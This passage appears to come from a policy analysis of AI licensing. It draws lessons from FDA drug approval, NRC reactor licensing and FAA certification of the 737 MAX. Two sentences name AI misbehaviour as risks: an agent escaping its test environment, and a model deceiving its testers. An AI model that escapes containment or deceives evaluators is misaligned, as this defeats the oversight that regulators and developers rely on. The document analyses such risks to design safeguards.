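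The FDA's methods of gathering evidence are much harder to copy. A randomized trial depends on giving a drug to some patients, withholding it from similar ones, and waiting for harm to appear. AI evaluators can randomize smaller experiments, such as testing whether novices do better at a laboratory task with a model's help, but they can't run a trial of a catastrophe without letting it happen. People who would misuse a model also look for its weaknesses deliberately, so a random sample of ordinary users would reveal little about what they could do. Carpenter (2024), who also studied the FDA's deadlines, adds that regulators may have no reliable probabilities for AI harms.

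Drug trials also depend on patients being largely independent. One patient's bad reaction doesn't cause another's, so researchers can use results from a few thousand people to predict what will happen to millions. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than one patient in 1,000 will have it. By the same arithmetic, showing that a model adds less than a 0.06% yearly chance of catastrophe would take 5,000 model-years without a catastrophe. Twelve models in constant use would take more than 400 years to reach that total. Even then, the evidence would be weaker than the total suggests, because models that share training methods can share flaws.

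The people who bear the risk differ as well. A patient with pancreatic cancer who takes a doubtful drug mostly risks his own health, so a high rate of false approvals can be reasonable for him. The victims of an AI-assisted epidemic would mostly be people who had never used the model. An analyst can therefore use the drug studies to estimate delay and lost products, but needs other evidence to estimate how many catastrophes a license would prevent.

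## What reviews of nuclear licensing found

Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI than drugs are in that the harm people fear most is rare and very large, and falls mainly on people who never chose the product. Building or running a commercial reactor in the United States requires permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Researchers know fairly well what applicants pay for that permission, but much less about how far licensing raises the cost of building plants. Nobody has measured how many accidents it prevents.

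### How a reactor gets a license

On the older route, a company gets a construction permit for a preliminary design, then applies for an operating license when the plant is nearly finished. Every American reactor now running was licensed this way, except two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Companies could start building before settling every detail, but they risked owning a finished plant they could not use. The owners of Seabrook in New Hampshire completed their reactor in 1986 and waited until 1990 for a full-power license, largely because of a dispute over evacuation plans.

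In 1989 the NRC added a combined license, which lets a company build a plant and then run it if the plant passes tests set out in advance. A reactor vendor can also have a standard design certified, so later applicants don't have to justify the design again, and a utility can have a site approved before it chooses a reactor.

A training license followed by a deployment license would copy the two-step route and its main risk. A developer would pay for the training run before learning whether it could release the model. The combined license reduces this risk by moving the main decision ahead of construction. That works for reactors because engineers can describe a reactor in great detail before anyone builds it, but developers can't describe a model's abilities nearly as well before they train it.

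The NRC bills applicants by the hour. Its *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives an average of 179,395 staff hours for a design certification, 89,261 for a combined license and 29,104 for a site permit. At the 2024 rate of $317 an hour, the fees for an average certification come to about $57 million. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), an advocacy group for advanced reactors, argues that these fees slow innovation and points out that the Federal Aviation Administration charges nothing for licensing.

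Fees are a small part of what applicants spend. Some people had read an Energy Department presentation as saying that a license costs $800 million. Bradford (2015), in *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews*, replied for the NRC that most of that was the designer's own spending on development and testing, and that designers of recent large reactors had paid the agency $50 million to $75 million. A fee of $57 million would matter even less to an AI developer, since in the running example it equals the cost of about three and a half days of delay for one model.

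### What the NuScale review took

The best-documented recent case is NuScale, which designed a small reactor for factory production. The company's figures come from its 2020 announcement and from *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review of the NuScale Power, LLC*, a letter to the NRC by NuScale's vice president for regulatory affairs, Bergman (2021). The fee forecast comes from *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018), by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

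| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Preparing the application | Over $500 million and 2 million hours of labor |
| Documents | Over 12,000 pages, plus 2 million pages for audits |
| Review | Over 250,000 hours |
| NRC fees, as forecast in 2018 | $67 million to $77 million, including $12 million before the application |

Fees were therefore no more than about 15% of what NuScale spent on preparation. An analyst can't count the whole $500 million as a cost of licensing, because a careful company would have tested a new reactor even if no agency had required it. Bergman complains that reviewers demanded more design detail and test data than they needed, but he doesn't estimate what the company would have spent without those demands.

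The length of the review depends on which events one counts as its start and end. The dates below come from NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*, the certification rule in the Federal Register, and Fortune (2023), which reported that the rule would take effect in late February 2023. The Nuclear Energy Institute dates the first discussions to 2008.

| From | To | Time |
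|---|---|---|
| NRC accepts the application, March 2017 | Final safety evaluation, August 2020 | 41 months |
| Date of the application, December 2016 | Final safety evaluation, August 2020 | 44 months |
| Date of the application, December 2016 | Certification takes effect, February 2023 | Just over 6 years |
| First discussions with the NRC, 2008 | Certification takes effect, February 2023 | About 15 years |

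The NRC had planned 42 months for the review, and by that schedule it finished on time. A customer who wanted a certified reactor waited much longer and would still have needed a license for a particular site.

The two sides disagree about why the review was so laborious. NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) attributes much of the work to an unfinished design. NuScale applied before completing its piping design or its tests of a valve in its new emergency cooling system, and it kept changing the design during the review. The staff also admit that they gave NuScale no estimate of the hours they would bill and that they exceeded their internal estimates. Bergman says that applicants who disagree with the staff have no established way to appeal, so they usually give in to keep the application moving, even when their engineers see no safety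 benefit.

The review may well have made the reactor safer. Among other things, the design changes addressed the possibility that a chain reaction could restart after the emergency cooling system had operated. But the NRC doesn't separate the changes its questions prompted from those NuScale made on its own, and an analyst would need that breakdown to credit the review with a benefit.

NuScale's review was quick by past standards. Earlier design certifications took seven to ten years, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute. In 2017 dollars, review costs rose from $24 million for a design submitted in 1989 to $95 million for one submitted in 2007 and still under review in 2015. The review of NuScale's second design was faster still. The NRC accepted that application in July 2023 and approved it in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule, though the company had submitted the documents by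 the end of 2022.

Even the faster pace would be too slow for AI. In the running example, a 41-month wait for one model would cost residents $20.5 billion if the model kept its value. In practice, the model would be obsolete before anyone could use it, so a license this slow would be close to a ban.

### How much of the construction cost regulation explains

NuScale's $500 million is small next to the cost of a large nuclear plant, since the estimate for Vogtle's two new reactors had reached $25 billion by 2020. If licensing made American nuclear power expensive, it did so mainly through its requirements for builders and the delays that followed.

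*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Overnight costs exclude interest during construction. American costs rose steeply from the late 1960s, French costs rose much more slowly, and South Korean costs fell. All three countries licensed their reactors, so the need for a license can't by itself explain the American increase.

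However, the comparison doesn't show that American regulation was harmless. South Korea also had one utility that repeatedly built similar plants. Overnight costs leave out the interest that builds up while a half-finished plant waits, which is one of the main ways slow licensing would raise costs. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* that independently verified cost data for South Korea are largely missing.

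Eash-Gates and colleagues studied 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even among plants of the same standard design, so a change in the mix of designs can't explain the trend. For one common Westinghouse design, the researchers then divided the increase between 1976 and 1987 among 61 cost accounts:

an account's share of the increase = (its later cost − its earlier cost) / (total later cost − total earlier cost)

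Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase. These include engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, but not the materials, labor and equipment that go into the plant itself.

Supporters and critics of regulation could both use this figure, because accounts show what a builder paid for but not why. A builder might have hired another supervisor because an inspector demanded more paperwork or because the site was badly run. The engineers who compiled the cost data in the 1980s mostly blamed regulation, citing in 1988 the spread of safety rules, designs that kept changing to meet them, and managers preoccupied with inspections. In a separate analysis, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed only part of the increase to safety regulation, and found that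 falling labor productivity and greater use of materials also contributed.

Rules that changed during construction probably did the most damage. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables that controlled safety equipment. The NRC then required better fire protection and more separation between such cables. Even a modest change like this may force a company with a half-built plant to redraw plans, tear out finished work and pay idle crews, while interest accumulates on the money it has already spent. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to many more such changes, and plants then under construction cost far more than those already finished.

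Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, tried to estimate the regulator's share of overruns. They compared two cost models of the same type of reactor entering service in 1987. A typical project cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months, and a well-run one cost $1.46 billion and took 72. In their model, rework accounts for 48% of the overrun, including extra interest, and the regulator accounts for 36% of the overrun from rework. Multiplying the two puts the regulator's share at about 17% of the total overrun, before adding its share of the interest.

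This estimate is illustrative, not measured. The researchers assumed values for the competence of the designers and builders, calculated how much rework these left unexplained, and attributed the rest to the regulator, assuming it had caused construction to start with incomplete designs. If they had assumed less competent designers, the regulator's share would have been smaller. The gap between the two projects may be more telling. Both types of plant entered service in the same year under the same agency, yet one cost 74% more than the other, so much of the difference must depend on management or on how far along a plant was when the rules changed.

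Regulation therefore explains a substantial part of the American cost increase, but no study supports a precise estimate of its share. An AI agency could avoid the best-documented part of the problem by judging each model under the standards in force when the developer applied, with an exception for newly discovered dangers.

### Deaths from the fuels used instead

When a country builds fewer reactors, it burns more coal and gas, because its electricity use doesn't fall to match. The added pollution kills people, and a complete analysis of nuclear licensing has to count those deaths as a cost.

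Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would have produced the same electricity, and multiplied the output by published death rates:

deaths prevented = electricity from nuclear power × (deaths per unit from the replacement fuel − deaths per unit from nuclear power)

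The death rates used were about 29 per terawatt-hour for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear power. The coal rate is very uncertain, ranging from about 7 to 114.

The choice of replacement fuel matters just as much. A large reactor produces roughly 8 terawatt-hours a year. At these rates, replacing that output with coal would kill about 230 people a year, and replacing it with gas would kill about 22. The coal figure may be too high for the United States, because modern American coal plants are cleaner than the European ones behind the estimate.

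*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) examines what replaced nuclear power in Germany after 2011, when the government closed reactors early in response to the Fukushima accident. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from power plants and used it to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports made up most of the lost output. The researchers then estimated where the extra pollution went and how many people it killed. Their 2019 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, including the cost of about 1,100 deaths. The published version gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

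The German study is more convincing because an accident on another continent caused the closures, not a change in German electricity demand. But both studies measure the value of having reactors, so to estimate the cost of licensing, an analyst would also need to know how many plants companies would have built under a milder system. According to President Trump's May 2025 order on the NRC, the government authorized 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, and only two of those authorized since then have entered commercial operation. But slower growth in electricity demand, high interest rates and cheap gas would have stopped many projects under any regulator.

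Users of a blocked AI model would also switch to a substitute, perhaps an older model or a foreign one with weaker safeguards. In the running example, a license that removes 20% of the risk of catastrophe is worth $20 billion a year, slightly more than a 90-day delay costs. If substitutes add back a quarter of the risk removed, the benefit falls to $15 billion, which is less than the delay costs.

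### Why the record can't show avoided meltdowns

The low number of American reactor accidents is weak evidence that licensing made reactors safe, since an agency that licensed no reactors would have no accidents either. American companies finished dozens of reactors in the 1980s but have started very few since the 1970s, so accidents are rare partly because there are fewer reactors than there might have been. The plants that were built also haven't run long enough to show how safe they are. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one serious meltdown in a large commercial plant, at Three Mile Island. The NRC's benchmark is that core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. If plants just met that benchmark, the chance of at most one such accident by now would be about 91%. If they were five times as dangerous, it would still be 29%.

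Accident statistics also can't separate the effect of licensing from operators' other reasons to be careful. A meltdown destroys an asset worth billions of dollars, and after 1979 the industry set up its own inspection body because one company's accident could close everyone's plants. Some NRC requirements concern events so rare that accident records will never show whether the requirements work. Bergman objects that NuScale had to analyze some events with frequencies well below one in a million per reactor-year. With about 95 reactors running, even a one-in-a-million event would happen only about once in 10,000 years.

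The same difficulty would arise much sooner with AI. If a license cut the yearly chance of catastrophe in the running example from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of going 20 years without a catastrophe would rise from 82% to 90%. Twenty years without one would therefore be weak evidence that the license had worked.

Nuclear engineers partly get around this by studying near misses. When a pump fails, the NRC can estimate how likely the failure was to lead to a meltdown, using diagrams of what else would have had to go wrong. An AI regulator could also record near misses, such as an agent escaping its test environment, but it would have no comparably reliable way to calculate how close each one came to a catastrophe.

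### The backfit rule

The NRC limits its own power to impose backfits, which are new or changed requirements for a plant it has already licensed. Before imposing one, the staff must normally show that it would substantially increase public protection and that this increase justifies the cost. They can skip the cost test if a plant breaks existing rules or if the change is necessary for "adequate protection", the minimum level of safety under the Atomic Energy Act.

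A federal appeals court threw out the first detailed version of the rule in 1987 because it could have let the NRC consider costs even when setting that minimum. The agency reissued the rule in 1988 with the exception stated explicitly. It also stated that "adequate protection is not absolute protection or zero risk", a line the Nuclear Energy Institute quotes when it argues for lighter reviews.

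The test is hard to pass when the harm is very rare. In 2012, after Fukushima, the NRC's staff recommended filters on the emergency vents of American reactors with similar containment buildings, so that operators could release pressure without spreading as much radioactive material. The benefits the staff could express in dollars did not cover the cost, and the staff relied partly on benefits they could only describe. The commissioners required stronger vents but eventually declined to require filters. Whether the rule prevented wasteful spending or blocked a sensible precaution depends on one's view of the meltdown risk.

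An AI license could include a similar rule for conditions the agency adds after release. If a new safeguard cost developers $500 million a year in the running example, officials would have to show that it lowered the yearly chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe by at least one in 20,000. They could almost never prove this from past events, so the law would have to let them rely on tests and expert judgment. Without an exception like the one for adequate protection, the rule could leave a dangerous model in use while officials gathered evidence.

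The NRC's rule also protects mainly companies that already hold a license. Bergman notes that new applications don't get the same protection and that staff can change their position during a review. This gap would matter more for AI, because developers replace models so often that protection for existing licenses would soon cover few models in use. The gap would also favor established firms over new ones. Congress could extend the cost test to demands made during an application's review that go beyond the agency's published standards.

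### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress and the president have both concluded that the NRC was too slow. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut hourly fees for advanced reactor applicants, starting in October 2025, and told the agency to make efficiency part of its mission. Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed on May 23, 2025, went much further. POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) describes deadlines of 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 months to decide whether existing ones can keep running. The order also gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations.

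The order calls for enforcing the licensing deadlines by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can collect. A late decision then costs the agency money, but the applicant still can't build until it gets a license. AI licensing could include the same incentive. This would be safer than automatically approving applications when the deadline passes, but it might encourage hasty decisions of the kind critics suspect at the FDA.

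The first new set of rules, Part 53, became final in March 2026. It is optional and relies much more on calculated risk than on detailed instructions. According to Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, applicants propose their own measures of risk and show that their design meets them. This approach suits new kinds of reactor that the old instructions don't fit. It would be harder to copy for AI, because developers have no accepted method for calculating the chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe.

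In July the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of its older licensing rules. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, which would miss the order's November deadline. Smaller rules moved faster:

| Rule | Date in 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of government data | Final on October 22 | Applicants may rely on tests from Energy and War Department reactors |
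| Contested hearings | Published on November 3 | Hearings should finish within 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on complexity |
| Safety advisory committee | Published on November 17 | Outside experts review fewer applications and concentrate on new safety issues |

The hearing rule applies to cases that the NRC announces from December 3, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Hearings will run alongside the staff's technical review instead of after it. The advisory committee rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports estimated savings of $390,058 a year at a 7% discount rate and $354,018 at 3%. These savings are tiny compared with the cost of a serious accident, so the change is worthwhile only if the dropped reviews would have found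 almost nothing.

The agency already claims faster results. It granted TerraPower the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, and it finished one license renewal in less than 12 months, its fastest renewal review. But it is losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high attrition and a White House budget proposal for 2027 that would cut nearly 200 more positions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced staff and would replace them with interns and fellows.

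With fewer experienced reviewers and shorter deadlines, the NRC will have to either miss some deadlines or examine designs less closely. Missed deadlines will show up within months, but a design flaw that a tired reviewer overlooks may not show up for decades, or at all.

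## What reviews of aircraft certification found

The Boeing 737 MAX, the best-documented recent case of aircraft certification, was a false approval, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed its own procedures and certified an aircraft with a fatal flaw. Supporters of AI licensing often point to aviation, where fatal accidents on American airlines have become very rare. Khan notes that Anthropic's June 2026 framework also borrows from the FAA.

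### How an aircraft design gets approved

A manufacturer needs a type certificate for a design, a production certificate for the factory and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. For the type certificate, the manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which safety rules apply. The manufacturer then uses calculations, ground and flight tests to show that the design meets them, and the FAA decides whether it does. If the agency does nothing, the aircraft can't carry passengers. After approval, the FAA can order owners to make repairs, or ground every aircraft of that type.

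Boeing applied to certify the MAX in January 2012, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2020), and the FAA approved it in March 2017. An analyst shouldn't count those five years as delay, because the review ran alongside design and testing. An AI agency could also start its review during development, if the developer had settled enough of the model to assess.

Manufacturers' own employees do most of the checking in aircraft certification. The FAA has delegated some of this work to them for more than 50 years, and called them authorized representatives during the Boeing 737 MAX review. They were meant to handle familiar, low-risk items while the FAA kept the new or critical ones. But four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development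 & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). For the MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

### What the FAA did not know about the MAX

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down repeatedly.

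Boeing expected pilots to recognize the problem and switch off the motor that MCAS controlled. FAA guidance assumes they will react within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA, and no rule required it to. In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but did not report them to the FAA.

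Boeing also changed MCAS during flight testing without redoing its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. FAA staff involved in the flight tests knew about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certification did not, according to Courthouse News. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's authorized representatives were not independent enough. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives said they had experienced undue pressure.

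Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But a staff investigation for the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee was also critical, finding that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

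Less delegation might not have been enough. Some FAA staff already knew about the changes to MCAS, and the agency had earlier missed a serious fire risk in the Boeing 787's batteries. The inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, so the process was inadequate.

An AI agency would be tempted to delegate too, especially if it had few evaluators of its own. In the running example, halving a 90-day review would be worth about $8.9 billion a year. As with tighter deadlines, a small rise in risk could cancel the gain, and here a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the yearly risk of catastrophe would do so. The agency could reduce the danger by requiring developers to hand over every relevant test result, including those from tests it had not asked for.

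### The risk estimate after the first crash

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Eight days later the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. In December its analysts predicted that without a fix to MCAS, more than 15 fatal crashes would kill over 2,900 people in 30 years. They assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly and that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft.

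The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

Most of the risk in the prediction of 15 crashes lay years ahead. Spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, 15 crashes is one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. If about 350 aircraft flew for the seven months until the expected fix, the chance of another crash was about 2%, and the expected number of deaths was about four. At $10 million for each death avoided, close to the Transportation Department's figure at the time, the benefit of grounding the fleet was about $40 million. Grounding would have cost far more, since Boeing later estimated that the much longer grounding cost it over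 $18 billion. A benefit-cost analysis with the FAA's inputs would therefore have supported its decision not to ground the fleet, even though the prediction of 15 crashes makes that decision look indefensible.

The problem was the calculation's inputs. Little evidence supported the assumption about pilots, and Boeing's own test pilot had reacted too slowly. If half of pilots had failed to react properly, and the rest of the calculation held, the FAA should have expected about one crash before July. HSToday reports that the inspector general later found the agency lacked measurements of how pilots react in abnormal situations and hadn't updated its guidance on these estimates for more than a decade. Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* reports that a National Academy of Sciences review made 13 recommendations. Inquirer's *Independent review urges updates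 to FAA risk reports* adds that the FAA had only one recognized expert on the method.

An analyst estimating how often safeguards on an AI model would fail could easily make the same mistake. She should show how the result changes if the safeguards fail 50 times as often as she expects.

The case also shows that an agency may have the power to stop a product and not use it. Officials who approved an aircraft may be reluctant to admit a mistake, which would make a licensing office slower to act after release than one that had approved nothing. The FAA's behavior after Lion Air fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. In January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, another version of the MAX, the FAA grounded 171 of these aircraft, by its own account within hours.

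### Changes to delegation since 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work. For critical design features, the agency must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates anything. The chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) urged the agency to apply the law without delay. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Keeps Commitment to Safety with 737 MAX Oversight Hearing* describes a later hearing on whether the FAA was meeting the law's deadlines.

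An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganization of its delegated staff had given managers fewer chances to interfere, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs. By then the Alaska Airlines accident had also exposed problems in Boeing's factories. The head of the FAA said it was time to re-examine delegation and that the agency was considering an independent third party to oversee Boeing's inspections.

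| Date | Who does the checking |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | The FAA takes over issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX |
| November 2020 | The FAA clears the MAX to fly again, having judged the design changes itself |
| January 2024 | The FAA bars Boeing from increasing MAX production |
| September 2025 | Boeing may again issue some certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternating weeks with the FAA |
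| July 2026 | Makers of many more small aircraft may certify their own designs |

The FAA had set no criteria for returning this authority to Boeing, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). An AI agency that takes a task back from a developer should decide in advance what the developer must do to regain it.

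The panel blew out because of a production error, not a flaw in the approved design. This problem would rarely arise with AI, because every copy of a model's weights is identical. But developers can change the filters and instructions around a model every week, so officials would still need to check that the product in use is the one they licensed.

The FAA approved the 737 MAX as a derivative of the 737, which it first certified in 1967, so reviewers concentrated on what had changed. The DOT Office of Inspector General still lists its recommendation to update the rule for such aircraft as open. ControlAI's proposal to automatically approve "substantially similar" AI applications carries the same risk, because a small change can interact badly with the rest of a system.

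### What certification costs

Critics have long argued that certification keeps old designs in service. The Cessna 172, which the government approved in 1955, is still in production. In the Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013, Congress stated that the average small airplane in the United States was 40 years old and blamed regulatory barriers for the lack of new designs. A committee of FAA and industry experts had set a goal of doubling safety and halving the cost of certification. People sometimes cite this goal as if someone had measured the potential savings.

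The FAA responded in December 2016 by rewriting its rules for airplanes with up to 19 passenger seats. It replaced many detailed design instructions with safety goals, which manufacturers can meet by following industry standards that the agency accepts. In its regulatory evaluation, the FAA estimated the benefits at roughly $30 million over 20 years and the costs at a few million dollars at most. Less than half of the estimated benefit came from reduced paperwork, such as fewer case-by-case exemptions, and the rest from preventing accidents.

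These savings, under $1 million a year for the whole industry, can hardly explain why companies don't design new airplanes. The FAA counted observable paperwork but did not estimate the value of airplanes that nobody had designed, the kind of loss Peltzman tried to measure for drugs. Its evaluation therefore provides little evidence for or against the critics' claim.

Other evidence is mixed. American manufacturers shipped 17,811 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994. Certification was compulsory throughout, so it can't explain the collapse by itself. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits. Cessna stopped making piston-engine airplanes in 1986 and resumed after Congress barred most suits over aircraft more than 18 years old. But since 2004 the FAA has let makers of very light aircraft certify their own designs, and more than 100 models reached the market in about a decade. This suggests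 certification deters new designs, although many of the models were simple two-seaters already on sale in Europe.

The MAX is also evidence that an expensive approval process can make products more dangerous, by encouraging companies to fit new technology into designs that officials have already approved. Captain Daniel Carey, then president of the union for American Airlines pilots, told Congress that Boeing had designed the MAX to feel like older 737s so that airlines could avoid the training that a different certification would require, and that this led Boeing's engineers to add MCAS. An AI developer might similarly present a very different model as an update to a licensed one.

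### Why tests can't show that a jet is safe

The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that certification can't establish how safe a jet is. FAA guidance says any catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the arithmetic used earlier for drug trials, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. A thousand jets, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to do this, but flight tests of a new model last a few thousand hours. The NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached the same conclusion about flight software in 1993.

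Engineers fill the gap with calculations. They combine the failure rates of individual parts and assume they have thought of every way the parts could fail together. Downer objects that tests and calculations always differ from real use, and that someone has to judge which differences matter. To test an engine, for example, engineers fire dead birds into it, but they must choose how many, how large and at what speed. Some hazards appear only in service. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* describes a feature of the MAX's engines that can let smoke into the cockpit. It caused trouble in 2023, six years after the FAA approved the aircraft.

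Yet modern jets seem to come close to the required reliability. Downer attributes this to manufacturers keeping the same basic design for decades, changing it in small steps and learning from each accident over many millions of flights. On this view, engineers know a new jet is safe mainly from its resemblance to old ones. The argument is persuasive, although some large changes, such as electronic flight controls and composite fuselages, did not lead to more crashes. Manufacturers had first tried both technologies on military aircraft or less critical parts.

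Frontier AI models don't have such a history. If a developer replaces each model after six months, none will have a full year of service. But their hours of use add up quickly. If 100 million people each used a model for an hour a day, it would reach 3 billion hours in a month, which is enough to reveal rare errors in ordinary use, provided someone records them.

A service record is much less useful for catastrophes. It begins only after the agency has approved the model, so it can help only with decisions about later models. Those models need the closest review when they have new abilities, but that is when an older model's record is least informative. Ordinary use also reveals little about deliberate misuse, and an attacker who finds a way around the safeguards may be able to use it every time. Aviation regulators learned from crashes that killed at most a few hundred people each, but a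 $10 trillion catastrophe would do too much damage for an AI regulator to rely on learning the same way.

If Downer is right, an AI license would be most reliable for small updates to models that have been in use for some time. For a model with new abilities, the analyst shouldn't assume aviation's success rate. The agency could gain some experience by first licensing such a model for a limited group of users, but that would delay the benefits to everyone else.

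### Where aviation's safety record comes from

In August 2018 the FAA announced that deaths per 100 million passengers on American airlines had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018 these airlines had one passenger death. Type certification alone can't explain the improvement, because the government had been certifying aircraft since the 1920s, including in decades when far more passengers died.

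Much else changed in those years. Airliners got alarms that warn pilots of nearby terrain and other aircraft, and airlines trained junior pilots to challenge a captain's mistakes. Independent investigators studied each crash, and pilots could report their own errors with little fear of punishment. The government required or ran some of these measures, but none depends on the government approving a design before sale. Like reactor owners, airlines and manufacturers also had their own reasons to be careful.

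Airlines in different parts of the world fly the same certified aircraft with very different accident rates, so training, maintenance and air traffic control must matter a great deal. But this comparison can also lead people to overlook flaws in the aircraft. After the Lion Air crash, FAA officials told congressional leaders that it was a "one-off" and focused on the pilots' mistakes, although the aircraft had a dangerous flaw.

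Measuring what certification contributes would require comparing certified airliners with similar uncertified ones, and there are none. The closest substitute is home-built airplanes, which don't need a type certificate. According to a 2012 study by the National Transportation Safety Board, they made up about 10% of the American general aviation fleet but had 21% of its fatal accidents in 2011. However, amateurs build these airplanes and often have little experience flying them, so the lack of a certificate may explain only part of the difference.

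## Estimating the value of a veto before harm

The records of drugs, reactors and aircraft can't tell an analyst how many AI catastrophes a license would prevent. She has to build that estimate from its parts:

yearly benefit = baseline yearly chance of catastrophe × share of that risk the option removes × loss

In the running example, the baseline chance of a $10 trillion loss is 1% a year. Suppose the testing-and-stop option removes 60% of that risk and a deployment license removes 75%. The two options are then worth $60 billion and $75 billion a year. The veto, which is the power to block a model without proving it dangerous, is worth only the difference of $15 billion a year.

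The share removed depends on four steps succeeding in turn, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. The values below are invented, and many other sets would give the same totals.

| Factor | Testing-and-stop option | Deployment license |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers the dangerous model | 95% | 95% |
| Review gives officials reason to suspect it | 90% | 90% |
| Officials refuse it, halt it or set adequate conditions | 76% | 95% |
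| This prevents the harm instead of moving it elsewhere | 92% | 92% |
| Share of risk removed | 60% | 75% |

Only the third factor differs between the options, because officials can refuse a license on suspicion but need evidence of an imminent catastrophe to halt a model. The totals are optimistic. An option would remove only 41% of the risk if all four factors were 80%, and only 24% if they were all 70%.

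The analyst should also weight each factor by risk, not by the number of models. An agency that catches nine dangerous models in ten removes much less than 90% of the risk if the one it misses is the most dangerous, and a model that can deceive its testers might well be.

The baseline chance is the least certain input. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that regulators can assign probabilities to AI harms, some of which nobody has imagined yet. They conclude that the conditions for FDA-style approval of AI may not exist yet but could develop. The formula can't supply the baseline chance, but it shows how much the veto's value depends on it. The veto is worth $1.5 billion at a baseline chance of 0.1% a year and $45 billion at 3%.

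### Whether the rule covers the dangerous model

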